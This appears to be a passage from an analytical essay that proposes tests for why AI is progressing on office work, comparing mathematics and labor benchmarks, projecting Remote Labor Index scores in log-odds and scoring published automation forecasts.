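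A sixth model is then released with a capability score of 150 and a mathematics score of 64, four points higher than expected. In the positive case, each extra point in mathematics goes with 1.5 extra points at work, so the forecaster raises the work prediction from 30 to 36. In the negative case, the prediction stays at 30. The mathematics score would still be a usable measure of general progress in the negative case, but a forecaster who already had the capability score could ignore the mathematics score.

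Five models are far too few for a test. Even if mathematics added nothing, the surprises would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.93 by chance about 7% of the time. The capability score also has to leave out mathematics tests, or it will absorb part of the effect the forecaster is looking for.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran a test of this kind on common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They scored 23 open models from six families on four common-sense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what someone wrongly believes. After they controlled for each model's size, family and scores on three other benchmarks, no correlation between the common-sense benchmarks and the other tasks was strong enough to rule out chance. With only 23 models, though, they could easily have missed a real correlation.

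They also fitted a forecast to five families and tested it on the sixth, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Common-sense scores clearly improved the forecasts for two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. For sarcasm, the forecasts were worse than guessing the average.

The models' rankings suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing a model. Between a common-sense benchmark and one of the eight tasks, the 23 models moved by an average of six places, compared with 7.7 if they were shuffled at random. Mathematics might do better or worse than common sense, so researchers should test it on each kind of work separately.

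Until recently, scores on paid work were too low for this test. In July, Scale Labs listed 15 results on the Remote Labor Index, and in 12 of them the AI had completed ten projects or fewer, so luck could explain most of the differences. The November 10 ranking is more useful. According to Welingelichte Kringen, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 17.1%.

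Fable 5.2 completed twice as many projects as Astra, far more than its general capability suggests. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) puts Fable 5.2 at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Astra at about 169, with overlapping margins of error. To tell the views apart, researchers need to know whether Fable 5.2 is also surprisingly good at mathematics, but FrontierMath scores are already too close to the maximum to show that. Researchers will need a harder mathematics test and several more models.

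### Easy and hard checks, with equal context

An accounting firm could run the third test by giving a model one client's records and two jobs. One is to reconcile the ledger with the bank statements, which a program can check, and the other is to advise the client on opening another shop, which nobody can judge for years. If the records contain everything both jobs require, missing context can't explain a difference in the model's performance. The firm should start with pairs of tasks that AI completes about equally often, so that neither is easier at the outset.

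Epoch AI's tests on its own work come closest to this, but they cover only 11 tasks, which is too few to divide into groups and follow over time.

The Remote Labor Index could supply more evidence if its developers sorted Fable 5.2's 141 failures by type, as Scale Labs did for the early agents. Those agents produced poor-quality work, incomplete work and corrupt files, and 14.8% of their failures had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changes from one view to the next. If progress depends on how easily work can be checked, corrupt files should almost disappear from Fable 5.2's failures, while poor quality should remain common.

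The successes reported so far don't fit the checking view well. Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI does best at sound, reports, looking up data and images such as logos, and that programming projects often go wrong, even though a program can test code more easily than it can judge a logo. However, Scale Labs gave almost the same list of successes for the first agents, the best of which completed six projects, so Welingelichte Kringen's list may not describe the newest models.

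### Lags across occupations

If OpenAI published each model's GDPval score by occupation, researchers could estimate when AI first matched professionals on half the tasks in each of the 44 occupations. They could then see whether the lag behind mathematics is longer in occupations where work is harder to check. Someone would have to rate that difficulty before seeing the lags, because knowing them could lead the rater to call any occupation with a long lag hard to check.

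With only 30 tasks per occupation, a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%, so the date for a single occupation would be unreliable. A pattern across all 44 occupations would be more convincing. But the best models now score over 85% overall, so they have probably passed 50% in most of these occupations, and researchers would need older models' scores to determine when that happened.

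Employment data already allow some comparison between occupations, though they measure something different. The clearest differences are among young workers, but people aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) sample in November 2022. If a fifth of them lost their jobs and nobody else did, total employment would fall by about 1.5%.

The lab finds that employment trends are related to how much people use AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they use it as an aid. To compare lags in employment, researchers would therefore need to know when AI began to take over tasks in each occupation, not just when workers started using it.

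### Office work after AI research speeds up

METR found that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025. If mathematics matters mainly because it speeds up AI research, AI should also have begun to improve faster at messy office work, perhaps after a delay. But the Remote Labor Index came out that month, so nobody knows how fast its scores would have risen at the old pace.

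Comparing companies would partly solve this problem. The companies whose research has sped up most should make the largest gains on messy work. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fits that prediction, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed only one more project than OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic may also have trained Fable 5.2 specifically for this kind of work.

The comparison requires the same measurements at every company, and METR's assessment covers only one. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. If several companies reported their progress on one shared list of research tasks, outsiders could see whose research sped up first and whether that company's models then pulled ahead at office work.

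### Projecting the Remote Labor Index

A forecaster who wants a date for the automation of freelance projects can extend the index's past growth. Percentages are awkward for this because they can't exceed 100, so forecasters often use log-odds:

log-odds = ln(successes / failures)

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 67% is the same size as a rise from 2.5% to about 5%, because each doubles the ratio of successes to failures.

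The best agent completed 6 of 240 projects in October 2025, which is a log-odds of −3.66 (ln(6/234)). By July 2026 the record was 38 projects, a log-odds of −1.67. The log-odds therefore rose by 2.0 in about eight months, or 0.25 a month. At that rate, the best agent would complete half the projects around January 2027.

This projection has already passed one small check. It implied a score of about 34% in November, and the actual score was 41.3%. With the November figure included, the log-odds rose by 3.3 in twelve and a half months. If they keep rising at that rate, the index will reach 50% in late December 2026 and 90% around the end of August 2027.

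The forecast depends heavily on which scores go into it, however.

| Scores used | Gain per month | Index reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to July 2026 | 0.25 | January 2027 |
| The same, if the new set-up alone would have doubled the first score | 0.16 | May 2027 |
| October 2025 to November 2026 | 0.26 | December 2026 |
| July to November 2026, without Fable 5.2 | 0.09 | January 2028 |

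The second row adjusts for the better software and longer working time that agents had by July. The last row excludes a single model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the best score in November would have been 21.3%, and the projected date would move back by more than a year.

Two points can't show whether a trend is linear, and a third adds little when the conditions have changed. The remaining projects may also be harder in ways the early scores don't show. In July the Center for AI Safety listed playtesting a real-time game among the jobs AI still can't do. If a tenth of the projects involve something like this, the index could stay near 90% until a model learns to do it.

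### Published forecasts

In November, the Center for AI Safety made a bolder extrapolation, quoted in Welingelichte Kringen, that the index doubles every three months. That fits the past year, since four doublings take 2.5% to 40%. Another doubling would bring the index to about 83% in February 2027, but the next would bring it to an impossible 165% in May. Hinchcliffe also warns against extending this doubling to 2030. The February forecast is still worth checking, because the log-odds projection gives only about 61% for that month.

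The center added that AI may soon be able to do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Nobody can score that forecast, because "may" and "soon" allow for any result.

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham more carefully predicted that the Remote Labor Index would take longer to saturate than GDPval or APEX-Agents. So far they are right, although the gap has narrowed quickly. They also expected that high scores on these tests would not mean the end of whole jobs, and that people would instead spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking AI's work. Surveying the same workers every six months about how they divide their time could test for this shift.

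Joshua Gans expects disruption across nearly all knowledge work by about October 2027, while Timothy B. Lee doubts that professions such as law will change that year as software has. Neither defined disruption precisely enough to settle the disagreement. A fair test would choose a measure now, such as the share of lawyers who hand at least half of their drafting to AI, and apply it to programmers as well.

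Anson Ho's forecasts for three of his own tasks are easier to score because each gives a date by which he thinks AI has an even chance of succeeding. If AI still fails at the first task in late 2027, that won't show Ho was wrong, since he gave failure the same chance as success. It would be more informative if AI missed all three dates, the last in early 2029, because that would happen only one time in eight if the tasks were independent and his odds were right. Epoch AI could check his forecasts as part of its regular trials.

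### What to look for by the end of 2027

The preview view will look much stronger if models match professionals on at least half of a fair sample of tasks in most white-collar occupations, and if they reach that level in occupations with hard-to-check work only a few months after the others. It will be stronger still if surprising gains on a new mathematics test come before surprising gains in office work, and if this pattern also holds for companies whose models were not used to discover it.

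Large differences in models' success rates between tasks with the same context would support the checking view. If models complete 90% of the tasks that a program can grade but fewer than half of those that only an experienced person can judge, checking is probably the main obstacle. Lags should then be longer in occupations whose work was rated in advance as harder to check.

The AI research view predicts that AI will get better at messy office work gradually at first, then much faster in many occupations at once, starting with models from the companies whose research has sped up most. If METR still finds a doubled pace at Anthropic in late 2027, but AI is improving at messy office work no faster than it did in 2026, this view will have failed its most direct test.

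The Remote Labor Index alone can't show which view is right. A score above 90% could mean that general ability had spread to freelance work, that companies had built good graders for it, or that AI had helped to build much better models. A score still below 50% would count against the faster versions of all three views, because the best model needs to complete only 21 more projects to reach 50%.
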